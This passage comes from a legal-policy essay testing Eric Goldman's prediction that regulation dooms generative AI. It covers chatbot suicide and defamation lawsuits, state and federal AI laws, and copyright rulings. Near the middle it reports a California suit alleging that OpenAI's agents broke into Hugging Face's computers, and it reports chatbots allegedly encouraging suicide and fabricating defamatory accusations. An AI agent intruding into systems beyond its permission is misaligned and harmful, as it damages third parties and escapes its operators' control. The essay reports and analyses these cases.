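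His argument fits the builder's case well, because nobody at the company meant to accuse the builder of anything. It is weaker when a company deliberately trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests or to treat political questions in a certain way. Those choices look like the editorial framing that Miers describes, and they are what a legislature that wanted to censor chatbots would most want to control.

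Salib says his view is a minority one. He cites Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who think a chatbot's outputs are often its creators' speech, and Cass Sunstein, who thinks they are the users'. Goldman's pessimism about the First Amendment therefore went against much of the scholarship at the time of his lecture. But in the first major test, in 2025, a judge declined to follow that scholarship.

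### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, killed himself after using it to talk to a version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google, where engineers had first built the underlying model. Garcia alleged that her son had become addicted to the app, fallen in love with the character and taken its replies as encouragement to kill himself.

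On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue. She allowed the defendants to raise their users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" so early in the case that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway also let the product liability claims proceed. Such claims can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, but courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also accepted that Google might be liable as the maker of a component.

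In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, Goldman attacked almost every part of the ruling. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. He partly blamed the defendants, who he thinks relied on listeners' rights to avoid calling themselves publishers, a label that could hurt them in defamation cases. In his view, they gave up some of their best arguments by doing so. He admitted that he was uncomfortable celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to the chatbot.

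On product liability, Goldman argued that online services are never products, and that the line between an app's design and its content is "illusory" because nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. He is right about some claims. A complaint that a character encouraged suicide is about the character's words, however a lawyer labels it. But someone can tell, without reading any conversations, that an app lacks an age check or a button for reporting problems. Goldman replied that the First Amendment barred the government from requiring age checks online, "until we hear otherwise". A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. That decision ended the flat rule he had relied on, though it did not settle the question for chatbots.

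Goldman was more persuasive about Google. If companies that supply models are liable for whatever other companies build with them, they may stop letting outsiders use their models. That would concentrate the industry further, as he had predicted regulation would.

The essay is mainly about legislation, and Goldman discusses lawsuits in a separate post. There he suggested that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The second outcome would not require any new law, since judges would be applying existing rules on negligence and defective products.

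More lawsuits followed, as Goldman expected. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, counts seven that one law firm filed against OpenAI in November 2025. In another suit, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts before he killed himself. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

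In January 2026, news broke that Character Technologies, its founders and Google were likely to settle the early lawsuits brought by Garcia and other families. With a settlement, no higher court would review Conway's ruling. Calvert, who believes that the First Amendment does protect chatbots' output, notes that a settlement would also leave open whether a chatbot is a product and how anyone can prove that it caused a suicide. If courts adopted his view of the First Amendment, most such claims would fail.

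### Defamation after Walters

Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A user had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it suggested that Walters had embezzled from the group. Walters sued in June 2023, and the judge at first refused to dismiss the case, as *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reported. She ruled for OpenAI after both sides had produced their evidence, because ChatGPT had shown warnings about its accuracy and the one person who saw the claim had not believed it. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

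The case suggests that AI companies can win under ordinary defamation law. It also supports Techdirt's point about cost, since OpenAI needed almost two years to win a case about a statement that one person read.

Google has found it harder to end such cases early. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google does not claim that the statements are true. Starbuck had complained publicly since 2023, and Google's legal department had received two letters from him before the tools produced any of the 22. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had cited the Walters ruling and its own warnings to users, but Adams replied that the Georgia court had decided Walters only after seeing the evidence.

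At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. Adams credited Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, highlights this "sensational" theory, which uses a chatbot's statement as evidence of its maker's state of mind. Such a statement is weak evidence, because the lawsuit is about the same software making things up.

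Google argued for dismissal on the grounds that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication or actual malice. It did not invoke Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. Google may still raise Section 230 later, but this motion was the obvious place to do so if its lawyers thought the law clearly applied.

In a second case against Google, James Keene, an author who says he once worked undercover for the FBI, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois let part of his claim proceed in September, and in October Keene added allegations that the false statements had continued long after he complained.

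A German court has gone further, in a case much like the builder's. Someone searched for a publishing house's name and the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview answered yes and described subscription traps and name changes meant to avoid detection. The publisher said the software had confused it with unrelated companies. Its lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information.

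On May 28, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation (LG München I, 2026). It treated the overview as Google's own content and denied Google the protection that European law gives to hosts and search engines. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had spared search engines from monitoring duties because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges did not think the same was true of AI summaries. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges also reasoned that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy, which is Volokh's objection to immunity.

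The Munich judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources themselves. Goldman had suggested that the law might expect users to do this, and the Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings, so the United States and Germany are diverging on the question. The Munich order is interim, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other German laws, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter in an appeal from the Hamm case.

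These outcomes do not come close to ending generative AI. None of the four rulings awarded damages, and the Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating specific claims. Google seems able to do that, since by the time of the judgment its overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that people mention in similar contexts.

### When an AI system acts

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The complaint is about what OpenAI's agents did to another company's computers and does not depend on who wrote their words, so Goldman's four possibilities do not help to decide it.

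Section 230 would not help OpenAI much either, because the break-in did not consist of publishing someone else's content, and a new immunity that copied Section 230 would have the same limit. The First Amendment would help just as little, since a person who breaks into a computer cannot usually defend it as free speech. The break-in is therefore the strongest example both of Goldman's premise that AI companies have no legal protection and of why they should not get it, because even the early internet's protections did not cover a company that broke into someone else's computers.

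## The predicted damage from regulation and the record since 2024

Goldman writes that without a liability shield, regulators have "a virtually limitless set of options" for controlling generative AI. He expects three kinds of bad law: ignorant, censorial and partisan. Ignorant laws are passed by lawmakers who misunderstand the technology or are responding to a moral panic. Censorial laws control what a system may say so that it favours the lawmakers' preferred account. Partisan laws do this to benefit one party, and Goldman expects them on subjects that already divide the parties, such as vaccines, transgender issues and abortion.

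Goldman thinks the number of laws will do harm as well as their content. Without a single national standard like the one Section 230 gave the internet, an AI company might have to follow fifty sets of rules. He predicts that only large firms will be able to afford this, leaving a few companies so powerful that regulators "feel pressure to keep intervening". The new rules would then raise costs again and drive out more firms. Pethokoukis endorsed this argument about a feedback loop.

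### How a fixed cost favours large firms

The loop depends on compliance costs that do not grow with company size. Suppose a state requires every AI developer to write a safety plan and hire an auditor, which costs each one $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up with $10 million in revenue, but 0.02% for a firm with $10 billion. The start-up closes. The state, now worried about the large firm's power, adds rules that raise the annual cost to $10 million. A mid-sized rival with $100 million in revenue would go from paying 2% of its revenue to 10%, while the large firm would pay 0.1%.

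A legislature can prevent this by exempting small firms. New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the law in the invented example had that threshold, the start-up would pay nothing and the smallest firm covered would pay 0.4% of its revenue.

The exemption helps less if states' requirements differ. If fifty states each required a different $2 million plan, the plans would cost a firm $100 million in total. That is 1% of the giant's revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a firm just over the threshold. So Goldman's mechanism depends on whether real laws exempt small firms and whether those laws are similar.

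### Bills and laws

As evidence of a flood of AI bills, Goldman cited a trade group's count of more than 400 in state legislatures in the first 38 days of 2024, six times as many as in the same period of 2023. The number kept growing, as he predicted. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports over 1,000 bills in 2025 and over 800 more by March 20, 2026. The 2026 total had passed 1,500 by mid-June, according to the law firm Goodwin's survey, *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

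Most bills do not pass, however. Goodwin cites a Stanford count of 150 AI-related laws enacted in 2025, at most about one in seven of the bills introduced. A tracker in Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) listed just over 200 state AI laws in spring 2026.

Many of the bills would also place no burden on AI developers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) describes the "vast majority" of the 2025 bills as harmless. Some set up committees to study AI, and others punished people who distribute AI-generated child pornography. But the same essay, from a think tank that is wary of state regulation, holds that this was no longer reassuring by January 2026. By then the bills covered liability, pricing algorithms, companion chatbots, occupational licensing and more, and states were taking different approaches to each. Goldman's bill count was weak evidence when he cited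 it in 2024, but a similar count would be better evidence now.

### Frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, which Goodwin describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, which imposes similar duties and, from 2028, requires outside audits.

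These laws resemble one another more than Goldman expected. The first version of RAISE differed from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties, but New York amended it in March 2026 to match California's law, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Still, a company can reuse most of its paperwork, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice.

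They also require little that is new. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that detailed rules could not keep up with the technology. Transparency rules address part of Goldman's complaint about ignorant laws, because making a company publish and follow its own plan depends much less on legislators' ability to foresee what AI will do.

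OpenAI had opposed similar bills before, but it endorsed the Illinois one. Goldman would suspect it of trying to hinder rivals. The revenue threshold makes that harder to believe when the rivals are start-ups, although a firm just above it might find the audits expensive. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build products on them. A developer could pass on its costs or withhold a model, even if small firms were exempt.

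### Chatbots and automated decisions

The laws on companion chatbots fit Goldman's prediction better. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors to take a break every three hours. Other states have followed with their own versions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills this year and describes the result as "increasingly fragmented".

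SB 243 has no revenue threshold, so it applies to a two-person company as well as to OpenAI. Goodwin warns that laws on companion chatbots may also cover ordinary chatbots that remember earlier conversations, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) also notes the risk of class actions and statutory damages. The duty to detect suicidal thoughts may even weaken users' privacy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* observes that a company may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive health data to meet that duty.

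The laws followed the deaths of teenagers such as Sewell Setzer, and requiring a crisis procedure is an obvious response to those deaths rather than a sign of panic. But these are also the laws most likely to cause the small-firm problem in the invented example. A suicidal teenager is no safer with a small company's chatbot than with a large one's, so an exemption for small firms would be hard to justify.

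A legislature can also retreat from regulation, as Colorado's did. Its AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' effects. Colorado delayed the law, then replaced it in 2026 before those duties took effect. According to Goodwin, the new act drops many of the governance requirements in favour of telling people about automated decisions and letting them seek a remedy.

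Goldman's loop does not account for a state repealing its own rules, as Colorado did. But Colorado's replacement act supports one of his lesser warnings. He predicted that legislators would struggle to regulate generative AI without also regulating other algorithms, and the new act covers "automated decision-making technology", a wider class of software than the original covered.

California's legislature went further in 2026 when it passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss someone solely because of an automated decision. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, note that no other state has such a ban. The bill would restrict employers' use of AI, but developers would remain free to build and sell the software.

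### Censorial and partisan laws

The best test so far of Goldman's prediction about censorship is a pair of California laws from 2024 against deceptive AI-made election material. One restricted people who distributed it, and the other required large platforms to block it. The creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge ruled against the first law under the First Amendment and the second under Section 230. Lawmakers had done what Goldman feared, but the two legal protections he had expected to fail for AI blocked them. The laws covered people and platforms sharing AI content, so the decisions don't settle whether a chatbot's own answers get the same protection.

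TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that states have narrow room to regulate chatbots' output, which "legislatures are not finding." If that is right, courts should strike down more laws, but Goldman's fear becomes more realistic if judges instead follow the caution of the Garcia ruling.

The clearest partisan measure was President Trump's July 2025 order that federal agencies buy only "ideologically neutral" language models, which was presented as a way to prevent "woke AI". A government that decides what counts as neutral can favour its own side, as Goldman predicted. But the order applies only to what agencies buy and does not stop companies from selling different models to other customers. State lawmaking has been less partisan than Goldman expected. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*,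 reports interest from both parties, writing for a trade association that has no reason to make legislators look good.

### Washington tries to override the states

Thirteen months after Goldman dismissed the idea of a shield as "ivory-tower fantasy", the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99–1 against the ban in July 2025, and in November Republican leaders looked for another way to pass it. Alvarez (2025), writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the plan also failed.

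In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and two other agencies to look for ways to override them. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended largely on what the agencies did. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours free markets, Commerce had not published its list by June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued the policy statement the order called for. Meanwhile, states were "increasingly" passing such laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

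The White House gave Congress a fuller plan in March 2026. It asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws, and proposed that states should not penalise developers when someone else uses their model to break the law. According to a New York Times report that Currier excerpts on an ethics blog, the plan also asked for guardrails against government censorship through AI.

That last proposal is the closest thing to Section 230 that any recent administration has offered the industry. It would protect a developer whose customer used a model to write a fraudulent email, but it would not obviously help with a libel the model itself generated or a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

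In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would suspend certain state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would face federal duties, including audits, much like those of the three frontier laws. Goodwin expects most of the other state laws to survive the bill.

The Senate's version is tougher. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would override state laws but require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The negotiators include Ted Cruz, who championed the 2025 ban. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

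Goldman was therefore wrong that nobody in power would try to protect AI, though Congress has so far not passed a law protecting it, as he predicted. He seems to have misjudged the reason. He blamed a public taught to fear AI and incumbents who would co-opt the regulators, but the 2025 ban on state AI regulation failed partly because Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted states to be able to protect people from technology companies. Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argues that both parties have good reasons to want this.

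### Copyright and licensing fees

Goldman also predicted that the incumbent AI companies would accept copyright licensing fees, because the fees would keep out poorer rivals. He expected this even though he thought AI companies could probably use other people's works without permission, under a leading precedent that let services copy material to produce non-infringing results. If competitors did not follow, he wrote, OpenAI would "undoubtedly endorse copyright reforms" that forced them to pay.

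OpenAI signed licences with publishers including the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, but it did not ask for the reforms. In March 2025, in the same submission in which it attacked DeepSeek, it urged the government to preserve AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted material. The licences give OpenAI current news and archives it could not otherwise use safely, and they reduce its risk of being sued. These benefits explain the deals more simply than an attempt to hinder start-ups would.

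The courts have partly supported Goldman's reading of the law, which turns on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in February 2025, a judge rejected the defence. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit called it one of the first major rulings on AI training. Ross had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival search tool, which was not generative AI.
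- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced adequate evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be illegal if authors could show that AI-written works were crowding out theirs.

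Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The sum would have destroyed most start-ups, and Anthropic could pay it because it had just raised $13 billion. The payment was for past piracy and included no licence for future training, so it does not fully match Goldman's entry barrier. A newcomer can avoid such a bill by buying its books, as Anthropic later did with millions of printed copies. Buying books on that scale is still expensive, so copyright favours rich companies to some extent, even where they win on fair use. Authors, newspapers, record labels and film studios have filed dozens of other suits, and a higher court that adopted Chhabria's view of the market could make licences necessary.

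### Three meanings of "doomed"

Goldman called his title provocative "but, I hope, accurately descriptive" when he announced the lecture on his blog. In the essay, he gives it three meanings: regulation of generative AI may "wipe it out entirely", leave "only a small number of large players", or deprive the public of benefits it would otherwise have had. In the 2025 abstract, he commits himself only to the third. He gives no date for any of them.

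*Extinction.* Generative AI has grown enormously since the lecture. Goldman put OpenAI's value at around $80 billion, and a share sale in October 2025 put it at $500 billion. That month the company reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Hartley, in *AI regulation is coming to your state*, estimates that 30 to 40% of the American labour force uses generative AI at work in 2026. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that founders and venture capitalists at a San Francisco technology week in October were "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach.

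But some officials now want powers that could stop a company. Florida's Republican attorney general is seeking to halt OpenAI's product development until a court finds it safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology* (2026). In November Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, proposed an emergency power to shut AI systems down and a cap on AI that improves itself, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). These powers are more drastic than anything Goldman cited in 2024, but they target dangerous systems and the companies that build them. A state could use them against a runaway agent without restricting tools that draft cover letters.

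A few companies build the most capable models, as they did before any of these laws existed. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, fifty times the annual compliance bill in the invented example. Goldman partly acknowledges this when he compares generative AI to polo, the "Sport of Kings", which only the very rich can afford. He says compliance costs will "compound" that problem. They may, but the cost of computing for frontier models is so much larger that it explains most of the concentration.

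New firms have also joined the leading group. Elon Musk's xAI and China's DeepSeek both started in 2023. DeepSeek and others publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download and adapt them. The best of these models trail the best closed ones by months. A small firm can therefore offer a good product without paying for a frontier training run. For such a firm $2 million is a serious expense, so the chatbot laws matter more to Goldman's case than the frontier laws do.

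Lost benefits are the best-supported meaning of "doomed", but also the hardest to test because, as Goldman says, "we'll never know what could have been." Some losses are visible. Illinois forbids AI to replace licensed therapists, which rules out a use that many people want and some could not otherwise afford, though it may also spare some of them bad treatment. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. Export controls also ended public access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, but they are a much older kind of law than anything included in the counts of bills.
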